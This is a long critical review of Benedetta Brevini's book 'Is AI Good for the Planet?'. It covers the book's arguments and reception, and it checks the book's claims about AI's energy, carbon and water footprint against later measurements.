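# Benedetta Brevini's "Is AI Good for the Planet?": its claims, its reception and the later evidence

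## What the book argues and the evidence it offers

*Is AI Good for the Planet?* is a short book about artificial intelligence and climate change by Benedetta Brevini, a media scholar at the University of Sydney. Polity published it in October 2021, about a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when governments and consultancies were promoting AI as a tool against global warming. Brevini argues that AI worsens the climate crisis because its supply chain uses up energy, water and minerals and leaves waste behind, and because its commercial uses strengthen an economy that runs on fossil fuels and rising consumption.

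### The author and the book

Before becoming an academic, Brevini worked as a journalist in Milan, New York and London for CNBC, the Italian broadcaster RAI and The Guardian. The Australian National University also introduced her as a media activist in its notice for a talk, *Is AI Good for the Planet?* (2021).

Brevini's field is the political economy of communication, the study of who owns and controls media and communication systems and how that ownership shapes society. In *Between Power and Nature*, Brevini (2026) lists four questions a scholar in this field would ask about AI: who owns the infrastructure, how the industry and governments interact, how companies organise the work, and how AI reflects and helps to justify existing inequalities. She adds a fifth question that her colleagues had mostly neglected, about what the equipment does to the environment.

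Brevini was asking that question well before the book. In *Carbon Capitalism and Communication* (2017), she and her co-editor Graham Murdock asked media scholars to look past texts and audiences and study communication systems as physical things that people build, power and eventually throw away. In her article *Black boxes, not green* (2020), she made the same point about AI and complained that public debate systematically avoided AI's environmental harm.

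*Is AI Good for the Planet?* is 128 pages long and has an introduction, three chapters and a conclusion. Chapter 1, "Defining AI", deals with hype, and chapter 2, "Controlling AI", with ownership. Chapter 3, "Why AI Worsens the Climate Crisis", starts on page 63 and the conclusion on page 91, so roughly two thirds of the text before the conclusion is about what people expect of AI and who profits from it. This order matters because half of the environmental argument depends on the economic one.

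### The argument

Brevini starts by defining AI. People talk about AI and "the cloud" as if they were weightless and so did no environmental harm. She prefers the European Commission's description of AI, in its 2020 white paper, as a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power. She makes this choice on page 40 of the book, as she recalls in *Inteligência Artificial, Soluções Artificiais* (2024), a revised Portuguese translation of a 2023 chapter. On page 41 of the book, she defines AI herself as "a set of technologies, machines and infrastructures" that need energy to compute and that use scarce resources from production to disposal. Her definition covers mines, data centres and discarded phones as well as software.

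She then asks who builds these machines, and for what purpose. She calls the few technology companies that control AI and much of digital life "digital lords", a term she had already used in a 2020 book about Amazon. These companies operate within what she calls data capitalism, an economy in which companies profit by collecting, analysing and selling data about people. According to Petersen's *Book review* for the journal *Prometheus*, she accuses governments of a "total abdication" in leaving decisions about the direction of AI research to corporate boardrooms.

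Brevini draws her evidence for the profit motive behind AI from the industry's own advisers. In the first chapter, she cites a 2017 McKinsey report, which estimated that companies could automate 51 per cent of the work in the US economy and save US$2.7 trillion in wages. She also cites an Accenture report in which 84 per cent of business executives believed they needed AI to reach their growth targets. She identifies three sources of revenue in these forecasts: higher productivity, lower labour costs, and new AI services that get people to consume more. The gains would go mainly to the United States and China, while poorer countries lack the infrastructure to share in them and have many farmers and factory workers whom automation could easily displace.

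Brevini uses the geographer David Harvey's idea of the technological fix to explain why governments expect a profit-seeking industry to help with the climate. A technological fix is a technology that its promoters offer as the answer to a social or political problem in place of changing the causes. Such fixes, she writes on page 26, have historically served "to remove barriers to capital accumulation, not to address inequalities". She draws a comparison with the 1990s, when writers such as Nicholas Negroponte and George Gilder promised that the internet would bring a new era of democracy. In a companion chapter from September 2021, *Creating the Technological Saviour*, she analyses promises of this kind as modern myths that, once accepted as common sense, make it hard for people to imagine any other arrangement of the economy.

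The climate argument follows from these steps and has a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the physical footprint of the supply chain. The indirect part is about what companies do with AI, and Brevini's main concern here is "uber-consumerism", her word for the extra consumption that AI drives. In her account, AI makes advertising more effective and products more personal, and it makes products cheaper by cutting production costs. People then buy more, and every additional purchase uses energy and materials and creates waste. In chapter 1 she supports this with a forecast by Rao and Verweij (2017), who expected 45 per cent of AI's economic gains by 2030 to come from stimulated consumer demand. However, the forecast belongs to the same consultancy literature that she criticises for its optimism, and if the predicted gains are exaggerated, part of the predicted consumption is too.

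The other indirect harm comes from the technology companies' customers. In an interview with The Syllabus, *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble*, Brevini points out that Google and Microsoft advertise their climate pledges while developing AI for oil companies. She believes that oil companies drill more when they become more efficient, so selling them AI works against those pledges.

Brevini does not deny that AI has environmental uses. One of her examples is a watershed in northern China, where researchers used machine learning to relate climate to water flow and to project future temperature, rainfall and streamflow. But she argues that helping to manage the effects of climate change does not make a tool green, because the tool still has an environmental footprint and does nothing about the use of fossil fuels. In the introduction, she writes that radical change requires challenging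 the "myths of limitless economic growth and boundless consumerism".

The direct and indirect parts of the case don't depend on each other. If every data centre ran on wind and solar power, most of the emissions from computing would disappear, but the argument about consumption and oil would still apply. AI would also still require mining and produce waste even if it turned out to have no effect on how much people buy.

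### From the mine to the dump

Brevini wants every discussion of AI's footprint to cover the whole supply chain, which she divides into three segments. She repeated this argument in a December 2022 article for the European Journalism Observatory, after the COP27 climate summit.

Brevini begins with the mining of lithium and other metals for computers and batteries. Lithium extraction has depleted water resources and drained wetlands in South America. Brevini borrows the word "technocolonialism" from the media scholar Mirca Madianou, who coined it to describe the use of digital technology in humanitarian work. She applies it to a supply chain in which former colonies provide the minerals and bear the damage while the products and profits go elsewhere.

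In the second stage companies build AI models from data, which is called training, and then use the finished models, which is called inference. Both take place mostly in data centres, halls of servers that draw electricity around the clock. How much carbon this emits depends on how utilities generate the electricity. Brevini cites the International Energy Agency (IEA), which put the share of fossil fuels in the world's electricity at 64 per cent in 2019 (38 per cent coal, 23 per cent gas and 3 per cent oil). With that mix, more computing means more emissions. The servers also produce heat, and many data centres use water to remove it.

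The last stage is disposal, when phones, servers and other equipment become electronic waste, or e-waste. Safe disposal is expensive, so towns and companies in rich countries often send the waste abroad. In a September 2021 talk, summarised in John Cabot University's *Is A.I. Good for the Planet?*, Brevini pointed out that many of the receiving countries are former European colonies. In her account, the same parts of the world are therefore involved in both the first and last stages of the supply chain.

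Engineers use life-cycle assessments to add up a product's environmental effects from mining through manufacture and use to disposal. Brevini covers the same stages but does not calculate a total. She told The Syllabus that nobody yet had an estimate for the entire chain, and that the best measurements covered the training of models and the carbon emissions of particular data centres.

### The claims that can be checked

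A number of Brevini's statements are specific enough to test. In her own terms, and with the sources she names, they are these:

- Training one common language model can emit more than 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The figure comes from Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum (2019) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Brevini compares it to five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, or to about 100 return flights between London and New York.
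- Data centres use 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year on average, more than some whole countries, Iran among them. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. She relies here on a 2018 article by Jones in *Nature* and a 2017 report by the IEA.
- If cloud computing were a country, its energy use would rank between those of India and Japan. For this Brevini cites the book itself and an earlier text with Murdock. She places the comparison right beside the 200 TWh figure and does not explain how the two relate.
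- Information and communications technology (ICT), which means data centres, networks and users' devices together, could grow from 1–1.6 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions in 2007 to more than 14 per cent by 2040. This is a projection by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi (2018), who expected data centres to make up 45 per cent of the industry's footprint.
- Efficiency gains in data centres have been too slow to make up for the growing demand for computing power.
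- Data centres need large and continuous supplies of water for cooling, including in parts of the United States and Australia that have suffered years of drought. Brevini's source is the sociologist Vincent Mosco (2017), and she gives no volume.
- Rich countries send much of their e-waste to poorer ones. Her example is Kenya.
- The market for AI in the oil and gas industry will grow from US$1.75 billion in 2018 to about US$4.01 billion in 2025, according to a forecast by the firm Zion Market Research. She also names individual deals, such as those between ExxonMobil and Microsoft and between Shell and the AI company C3.

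Some of these points can be tied to the 2021 book more firmly than others. Brevini cites page 68 of the book for the training figure and cites it again for the comparison with Japan and India. The other numbers appear in her later restatements, but their sources date from 2017 to 2019, so she could have used them in the book. Petersen locates a discussion of the whole IT industry's footprint on pages 82 to 87 and confirms that Brevini criticises the use of AI in fossil fuel extraction. The getAbstract summary of the book also mentions e-waste and the harm it does to marginalised communities. Brevini now often cites a forecast that lithium demand in the European Union will rise by 3,500 per cent by 2050, but the European Commission published it in June 2022, after the book came out.

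Brevini's evidence is all second-hand. She draws on academic studies, agency statistics, a market forecast and examples from the news, and her own contribution is the framework that connects them. The sources vary considerably in strength. Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions of particular training runs, whereas the 14 per cent figure is a projection more than twenty years ahead, and the oil and gas figure comes from a firm that sells market reports.

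Most of the figures also describe something larger than AI. The 200 TWh covers all data centres, whatever they were computing, and the 14 per cent covers every phone and network as well. Only the training estimate and the oil and gas forecast are specific to AI. Brevini addressed this objection in Context's *Q&A*, a later interview for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, where she said engineers had often asked her why she ties AI to the entire global supply chain. She replied that AI is part of that chain and now drives it, because the AI boom leads to more Nvidia chips, which lead to more e-waste.

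### What Brevini proposes

Brevini subtitles the book's conclusion "what we can do about it". According to Petersen, she calls there for public debate, better technological literacy, transparency about the environmental costs of AI, green activism, and more research that is open and free of corporate influence. getAbstract adds that she wants accountability from developers and the states that oversee them. These demands are general and mostly concern what the public knows.

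Two years later, Brevini (2023) proposed more detailed measures in *Artificial intelligence, artificial solutions*, the chapter that was translated into Portuguese. The first step would be to disclose AI's carbon footprint, which could be done with a label on technology products that lists their raw materials, carbon emissions and recycling options. Governments would require data centres to have a green certificate, with zero emissions as the goal. Manufacturers would have to make smart devices last longer and supply spare parts. Schools and public programmes would teach green technology literacy, by which Brevini means an understanding of how digital consumption harms the environment. She would even ban products that need a great deal of data and energy.

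The book and the chapter therefore both call for transparency and literacy. It is safest to credit the label, the certificate and the rules on device lifetimes to the chapter, since Brevini does not refer back to the book for them and Petersen does not mention them among the book's demands.

Brevini discusses ownership in all of these texts. She analyses it in the second chapter of the book. In the 2022 article and the 2023 chapter, she asks the public who should own and control the infrastructure that AI depends on, but leaves the question open. She later told Context that Europe should take that infrastructure from the digital lords and make it public, much as Britain set up the BBC because it considered broadcasting too important to leave to the market.

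## How reviewers and the press received the book

The book got a friendly reception but little close criticism. Journalists mostly interviewed Brevini without questioning her figures. The only full academic review found is a 2022 essay in *Prometheus* by the machine learning researcher Eike Petersen. The journal printed an unfinished version by mistake, so Petersen posted the final text of *Book review* online.

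### Petersen's review

Petersen agrees with much of the book, starting with its account of who drives AI. In early 2022, eight of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology companies with large investments in AI, and governments felt they had to keep up. Petersen sees little reason to think that an industry working for profit will solve the climate crisis by accident. Petersen also accepts that training large models has a significant carbon footprint, and that rich countries leave much of the damage from mining and toxic waste to poorer ones, but is more hopeful than Brevini about emissions from training. Developers can track these emissions fairly easily, some AI conferences had begun to ask authors to report them, and researchers had found that quite small changes could cut them substantially.

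Petersen is less sure that AI makes people buy more. Petersen finds the idea plausible but writes that Brevini offers little scientific evidence for it, and that there does not appear to be much in the literature either. Consumption was rising long before companies used AI, so its continued rise doesn't prove that AI increases it. Petersen also cites a 2018 McKinsey forecast that a sizable part of the gains from AI innovation would go to companies that take market share from slower rivals. If a shoe shop's recommendation software attracts customers who would have bought the same shoes elsewhere, the shop earns more but the total number of shoes sold stays the same. The consultancy forecast of stimulated demand that Brevini relies on covers the whole economy, so customers moving between shops can't account for it. But it is only a forecast, and Petersen was asking for evidence that the effect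 exists.

Petersen would also have liked more about what AI can do for the environment, such as improve batteries and materials, use energy more efficiently, make recycling more precise, and help trains and wind turbines last longer through maintenance software. Brevini's examples are mostly about monitoring and forecasting. She told The Syllabus about drones that map forest biomass, software that predicts how wildfires develop, and sensors that help farmers plan their crops. Her argument that such tools only help people manage climate change holds for those examples, but not for a better battery or a more efficient factory, which can reduce fossil fuel use.

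Even so, Petersen shares Brevini's suspicion of technological fixes, arguing that harvesting drones do not remove the need to move away from intensively farmed monocultures, and that AI projects can distract people from cheap, low-tech solutions they have long known about. AI researchers also disagree about AI's net effect on the environment. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) describes one camp that expects breakthroughs in renewable energy and materials to outweigh AI's environmental harm, and another that points to its growing demand for energy, water and minerals.

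Petersen's broadest objection is that the mining damage and the e-waste are symptoms of an economy that rewards profit, consumption and products that don't last, and that AI is just one part of that economy. Petersen makes the same argument about AI in oil extraction, where the underlying problem is that people still extract and use oil. Petersen suggests that the title could just as well have been "Is the economy good for the planet?"

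Brevini would probably accept most of this, since she blames the myth of limitless growth in her introduction. The objection is a stronger criticism of her remedies. If capitalism causes the crisis, public debate, technological literacy and transparency are a small response to it, and Petersen calls her closing appeal "almost tame". Petersen doesn't have a ready remedy either, but mentions degrowth, doughnut economics and several other proposals for a different economy, and admits that they have had little uptake so far.

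d'Haenens, De Nolf and Zaman (2025), in *AI*, a volume of essays from KU Leuven, describe AI as both a symptom and "a further catalyst" of global inequality and unsustainable practices. If AI allows an oil company to extract oil that it would otherwise have left in the ground, then AI adds to emissions, even though the oil industry is much older than AI. So Petersen's point about causes does not settle whether AI does additional harm, which depends on how much it increases oil extraction and consumer purchases.

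Petersen also disagreed with Brevini about governments, finding her very pessimistic. Petersen pointed to rising carbon prices and the European Union's new laws on digital markets, digital services and AI, but conceded that the EU was struggling to enforce its existing data protection law. Brevini, however, complains in her essay for the volume by d'Haenens and colleagues that the EU's AI Act leaves sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct for companies.

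### How much of the industry's footprint belongs to AI

Petersen's most specific objection is that Brevini sometimes appears, unjustifiably, to attribute the entire IT industry's environmental footprint to AI. Petersen adds that AI is undoubtedly responsible, at least in part, for a significant share of that footprint. Neither Petersen in the review nor Brevini in her 2026 article estimates the size of that share.

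Brevini told Context in 2025 that her answer to engineers who raise the same point is that AI is embedded in the whole ICT supply chain. That answer confuses what AI depends on with what would not exist without AI. A chatbot depends on the user's phone, the mobile network, the undersea cables and a data centre. If every chatbot disappeared, people would still own phones and phone companies would still run their networks, but the owners of data centres would have little use for many of the specialised chips they have bought.

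Brevini is right about what AI depends on. That dependence is a good reason to look at mines and dumps as well as data centres, because a lithium mine harms the people who live near it whatever the lithium is for. But it does not show how much harm AI adds, because online banking, video streaming and computer games depend on the same phones and cables. Attributing the whole network's footprint to each of these uses would give a total several times larger than the real one.

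Life-cycle assessment has two standard ways around this. An analyst can divide shared equipment among its uses, for example by how much computing each one needs, or estimate how the total would change if one use disappeared. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recommends a comparison of the second kind for AI's benefits, between a useful application and the same activity over the same period without AI. This comparison works just as well for harms.

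Brevini's example of e-waste from Nvidia chips holds up under this test. Shipments of graphics processors to data centres rose from 2.67 million in 2022 to 3.85 million in 2023, according to a debate summary in the volume by d'Haenens and colleagues, and AI was the main reason companies wanted them. Her answer is therefore stronger now than it would have been in 2021, before the boom in generative AI. But the example only supports a claim about AI servers. It does not justify counting every phone and laptop as part of AI's impact, and those devices matter a great deal to the total. Petersen cites an estimate that by far the larger share of ICT's carbon footprint comes from making hardware and building infrastructure, and people would have bought much of that hardware without AI.

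Brevini still uses some totals that don't separate out AI. In her 2026 article, she cites the record 62 million tonnes of e-waste produced worldwide in 2022, then writes that generative AI is making this crisis worse. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the boom that followed can't have caused that year's record. She also repeats Belkhir and Elmeligi's projection for the whole of ICT in 2040.

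### Nature, endorsements and interviews

*Nature* covered the book in November 2021 in "Books in brief", a one-page column of short notices by Andrew Robinson. The headline mentioned "the climate costs of AI" alongside a book on Alzheimer's disease. The column recommends several new books at once, so the online claim that *Nature* named this one the best science book of the week is exaggerated.

The best-known people quoted in praise of the book appear in its publisher's marketing copy. The climate scientist Michael E. Mann urges people to read "this essential book", and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls it "bold, perceptive, and urgently topical". These endorsements help sell the book, so they carry less weight than an independent review. The copy also quotes Petersen's remark that the book "may serve as a spark for public discourse", but omits the sentence just before it, where Petersen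 writes that the book provides neither a fully comprehensive analysis nor final answers.

Most of the press coverage consists of interviews. The Syllabus published a long, sympathetic one and credited Brevini in the introduction with dispelling the myth of AI as a "magic wand". The interviewer challenged her on theory, asking several times whether enthusiasm for AI is a form of populism. Brevini thought it was closer to propaganda for the existing form of capitalism.

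The interviewer questioned her numbers less closely. Brevini compared the 284-tonne estimate for training a language model with about 234 kilograms for a flight from Rome to London, and concluded that training was "much worse". The interviewer said the two scales were not really comparable but moved on, though the point was worth pressing. The smaller figure is evidently one passenger's share, so the training run equals about 1,200 passengers' trips, enough to fill six or seven short-haul aircraft. That is a lot of carbon for one piece of software, but a company trains a model once and many people can then use it.

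DW, the German international broadcaster, interviewed Brevini for an audio episode, along with Anne Mollen of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Xueying Wu of Greenpeace East Asia and David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University. Rolnick is the lead author of a survey of ways to use machine learning against climate change. Petersen cites the survey as evidence of the benefits that Brevini passes over quickly.

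In the Context interview, the journalist Joanna Gill asked about inequality, energy efficiency and ways to limit AI's impact. Brevini distinguished between uses of AI more than the book's title might suggest. She wanted society to choose the technologies it needs, such as those that advance medicine or improve diagnoses, and asked whether data centres should use scarce water so that somebody can turn a résumé into a poem. She also said that researchers who do intensive computing often tell her they were given unlimited resources and needed only a third of them. If that is typical, researchers could use far less computing without giving up any useful application, but she offered it as an anecdote.

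### An "eco-political economy of AI"

Few other scholars appear to have discussed the book in detail. The debate summary in the volume by d'Haenens and colleagues cites it for the claims that AI's social and ecological harms fall mostly on marginalised communities and that its supply chains repeat colonial patterns of exploitation. Brevini is one of the summary's seven authors, so this is hardly independent support. Brevini herself has done the most with the book's argument, developing it into what she calls an "eco-political economy of AI".

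Brevini (2024) presented the approach in *An Eco-political economy of AI*, a seven-page chapter in the European Trade Union Institute's *Artificial intelligence, labour and society*. The volume grew out of a project that began in 2017, when the institute started running training courses for trade unionists. The venue was fitting because Brevini had told The Syllabus that unions were the most likely source of a different way of talking about AI, since they worry about workers losing their jobs. In 2026 she set out the approach at greater length in the journal *The Political Economy of Communication*, where she writes that the 2021 book had already called for it.

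Brevini still uses the same three-stage supply chain, but she has changed the range of knowledge she wants researchers to bring to it. In the abstract of *Beyond Water and Energy Footprints*, a keynote talk in Vienna, she welcomes the new public interest in AI's environmental harm but objects to "reductive frameworks" that look only at carbon and water. In her 2026 article, she explains what she thinks engineers miss. She cites a 2023 survey of research on greener AI by Roberto Verdecchia and colleagues, in which 76 per cent of the papers dated from 2020 or later. Most of the papers dealt with monitoring, tuning and comparing models, and in her view they did not address AI's overall ecological effects.

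To fill the gap, Brevini turns to geography and to research on environmental justice, which studies who bears environmental harm and who gets to decide about it. She borrows a list of four processes from the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and his colleague Björn-Ola Linnér, who developed it for climate policy:

- Enclosure: private owners take over public resources or authority.
- Exclusion: planners keep affected people out of decisions.
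- Encroachment: projects damage ecosystems, or move emissions elsewhere without reducing them.
- Entrenchment: inequality gets worse.

A researcher who applied the list to a new data centre would ask who obtained the water rights, whether residents had a say, what happened to the local river and who ended up poorer. Electricity meters don't measure any of this. Brevini notes that nobody had applied the list directly to AI, and she does not work through a case of her own. She also wants researchers to draw on Indigenous knowledge of caring for ecosystems, and on "wellbeing economics", which puts health, cooperation and justice ahead of growth. Wellbeing economics partly answers Petersen's complaint about tame remedies, because it at least names an alternative to the economy that Brevini criticises.

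The framework is a research agenda and does not yet include a method for adding the segments together or for deciding how much of a shared mine, network or dump to assign to AI, so Petersen's objection about counting still applies. It is also narrower than the book in that its three segments cover only the making, running and disposal of AI systems. They leave out uber-consumerism and the use of AI by oil companies, which were the indirect half of the original case.

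## Measurements of electricity, carbon emissions and water

The best-known figure in Brevini's argument is the 284 tonnes of CO2e she gives for training one common language model. The paper she cites gives that figure for something else.

### The 284-tonne figure

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum wrote *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) to make researchers who build language software notice how much electricity they use. They ran several published models on their own machines for up to a day and measured the power the chips drew. They then estimated the electricity used in training from these measurements and the hardware and training times the models' developers had reported. They added 58 per cent for cooling and other overheads and converted the electricity to carbon emissions at the average rate for the US grid.

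One of the models was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. Training the larger of its two versions emitted 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of CO2e. Training BERT, a Google model in wide use when Brevini wrote, emitted 1,438 pounds, roughly as much as one passenger's flight across the United States.

The 284 tonnes (626,155 pounds) is the estimate for a neural architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries out many model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had run such a search to improve the Transformer and reported that it took 979 million training steps. An ordinary training run takes 300,000, so Strubell and colleagues in effect multiplied the 192 pounds for an ordinary run by about 3,260. They put the lifetime emissions of an average American car at 126,000 pounds including fuel, so the comparison with five cars is arithmetically correct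 for the search. Training the ordinary Transformer emits about 0.15 per cent as much as one car does over its lifetime.

The estimate for the search was also far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Most of them worked at Google, and three had run the search. To save time, the Google team tested the candidate designs on a small substitute task, whereas Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training every time. This misunderstanding made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and Google's efficient chips and data centre explain the rest of the gap. Google has an interest in a low figure, but outsiders did not have the records needed to correct the estimate. The correction came out in April 2021, six months before Brevini's book.

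Developers also don't repeat such a search for every model. Google reused the improved design to train a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces how the "five cars" comparison spread. In 2019 one of the researchers publicised the original paper with a tweet showing its table of estimates. The tweet circulated widely, MIT Technology Review and Forbes covered the story, and people began to treat five cars as the footprint of training AI in general. Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025 and found that nine still repeated the claim. Brevini also repeated it in her 2026 article.

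### Training emissions since 2020

Brevini's figure of 284 tonnes is now too low for the largest models. Patterson and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's training of GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tonnes, so at least one real training run had exceeded her figure before her book appeared. Other models were well below it, including Google's T5 at 47 tonnes and Meena at 96.

Developers have since reported much larger emissions. Luccioni and colleagues cite 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 models, the latter 40 times the "five cars" estimate. Each total covers several models of different sizes. Brevini was therefore right that training a language model can emit hundreds of tonnes, although her example was wrong. The word "common" is also misleading, since few organisations can afford training on this scale.

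Google researchers Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that four good practices could cut the energy used for training by a factor of up to 100 and the emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. They predicted that total emissions would fall if the whole field adopted these practices. Two years later, Meta's emissions total for Llama 3 was about 20 times the estimate for GPT-3. Engineers had made computing more efficient, but companies used far more of it.

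Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Luccioni and colleagues found that disclosure peaked in 2022, when 10 per cent of notable new models came with figures for energy or emissions. They also found that 84 per cent of usage in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, was of models whose developers had released no information that could be used to estimate their impact.

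Judging by Llama 3, the largest models of 2026 probably emitted far more than 284 tonnes in training, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for disclosure, as the estimate for the architecture search showed. The policy primer *The environmental impacts of AI* (2026) considers highly ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now. It recommends environmental labels, much as Brevini did in 2023.

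### From training to everyday use

A model's carbon footprint comes from answering queries as well as from training. Patterson and colleagues (2021) calculate the total by multiplying the energy per query by the number of queries, adding the energy for training, and multiplying the sum by the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour. They cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that inference, the running of trained models, made up 80 to 90 per cent of the machine learning workload in 2019.

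Google published its own measurement in August 2025. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e. They counted idle machines and cooling as well as active chips. At that rate, about 5.4 billion prompts would use as much electricity as training GPT-3, which took 1,287 megawatt-hours. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day, so at the same rate its users would use that much electricity in a little over two days. This comparison mixes figures from different models and companies, but it gives an idea of how quickly the electricity used to answer prompts can exceed the electricity used for training.

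Critics such as Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao objected that Google had left out the water used to generate the electricity and had lowered its carbon figure by counting its purchases of clean power. At the average US grid rate for 2020, 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.10 grams, more than three times Google's figure. The median is also a poor guide to the heaviest users, and Google didn't include images or video.

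Even so, 0.24 watt-hours is far below the 3 watt-hours that journalists often quote for a ChatGPT request. Luccioni and colleagues traced that number to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. De Vries-Gao arrived at 3 watt-hours by combining the remark with Google's 2009 figure for the electricity used by a search. Of the 100 news articles in the sample, 53 quoted the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison.

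Simple text prompts are not the main reason for AI's growing use of electricity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. The energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling at least tenfold each year. But generating video, reasoning at length, or carrying out a many-step task as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Because of this range, nobody can estimate AI's total consumption by multiplying the number of prompts by a single energy figure, and the electricity use of data centres is a better starting point.

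### How much electricity data centres use

Brevini's figure of 200 TWh a year was about right for the late 2010s. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* gives the IEA's estimate for 2024 as 415 TWh, after five years of growth at 12 per cent a year, which implies about 235 TWh in 2019. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh. In November 2026 the agency projected roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about five times Brevini's figure (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

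The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, while use by all data centres roughly doubles. By its figures, use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, and use by all data centres rose by 17 per cent, or about 70 TWh. Unless other data centres cut their use, the AI-focused ones added at most about 70 TWh, so they used at most about 210 TWh in 2025, a little over two fifths of the total. This is only a rough guide to AI's share, since some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

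Brevini claimed that efficiency gains were too slow to offset growing demand. This was wrong about the decade before her book. Patterson and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* that found data centres' energy use had risen by only 6 per cent since 2010, while their computing capacity grew by 550 per cent. The claim became true after 2019, as energy use grew by 12 per cent a year and then by 17 per cent, even though each AI task took much less energy.

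In Brevini's article for the European Journalism Observatory, the comparison with Japan and India cannot describe the same electricity use as the 200 TWh she gives beside it. Japan alone uses around 1,000 TWh a year, and India now uses more than Japan. The comparison most likely goes back to Greenpeace, which wrote in *How Clean is Your Cloud?* (2012) that the cloud would rank fifth in the world for electricity demand if it were a country. Greenpeace used estimates for 2007 that came to a little over 600 TWh, which would have placed the cloud between India and Japan that year. That total included telecommunications networks as well as data centres, whereas the 200 TWh is a newer figure for data centres alone.

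### The forecast for 2040

Belkhir and Elmeligi extrapolated past growth to reach their figure of 14 per cent for 2040, which they expressed as a share of the world's emissions in 2016. Brevini leaves out the reference to 2016, so readers will take the figure as a share of emissions in 2040.

Later estimates put ICT's share of emissions far below the 14 per cent forecast for 2040. Brevini quotes the European Commission's 2022 figure of about 3 per cent in her Portuguese text. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, estimated 2.1 to 3.9 per cent for 2020 after adding parts of the supply chain that other studies had missed. Malmodin, Lövehagen and colleagues (2024), some of them employees of the network company Ericsson, estimated 1.4 per cent for the same year. To reach 14 per cent by 2040 from these levels, emissions would have to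 grow by 7 to 12 per cent a year for two decades. Data centres' electricity use has recently grown that fast, but the forecast also covers networks and devices.

The part of the forecast about data centres looks least likely. Belkhir and Elmeligi expected them to produce 45 per cent of the industry's footprint in 2040, or about 6 per cent of world emissions. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2 per cent of emissions from the electricity sector. That would be less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, which exceed 50 billion tonnes a year. To match Belkhir and Elmeligi's forecast, data centres' emissions would then have to rise about ninefold by 2040. Their forecast also counted the manufacture of equipment, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

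### Gas, coal and clean power on paper

Data centres still get most of their electricity from fossil fuels. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that coal supplied about 30 per cent, gas 26 per cent, renewables 27 per cent and nuclear power 15 per cent. The fossil share of 56 per cent is below the 64 per cent that Brevini gave for the world's electricity in 2019.

In the United States, developers who don't want to wait years for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired plants. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. For comparison, the agency counts 93 large "AI factories" worldwide with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). Reliable on-site gas power is expensive because the owner has to build 30 to 70 per cent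 more capacity than the data centre needs. Many of these plants may never run. Satellite images suggest that builders have started work on only about a fifth of the US projects, and gas turbines are in short supply.

The IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030, mainly because of AI, Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Their electricity use is projected to roughly double over the same period, so the agency evidently expects the power supply to become somewhat cleaner, but not quickly enough to stop emissions from growing.

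Saravanos and Stott (2026) point out in *The Myth of Green IT* that Google reported a 12 per cent fall in its data centres' energy emissions in 2024, although its electricity use rose by 27 per cent. Reported emissions depend on the accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies a data centre. Market-based accounting lets a company subtract the clean power it has bought, sometimes in the form of certificates from wind or solar farms elsewhere. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of emissions for its Llama 3 models under location-based accounting and zero under market-based accounting.

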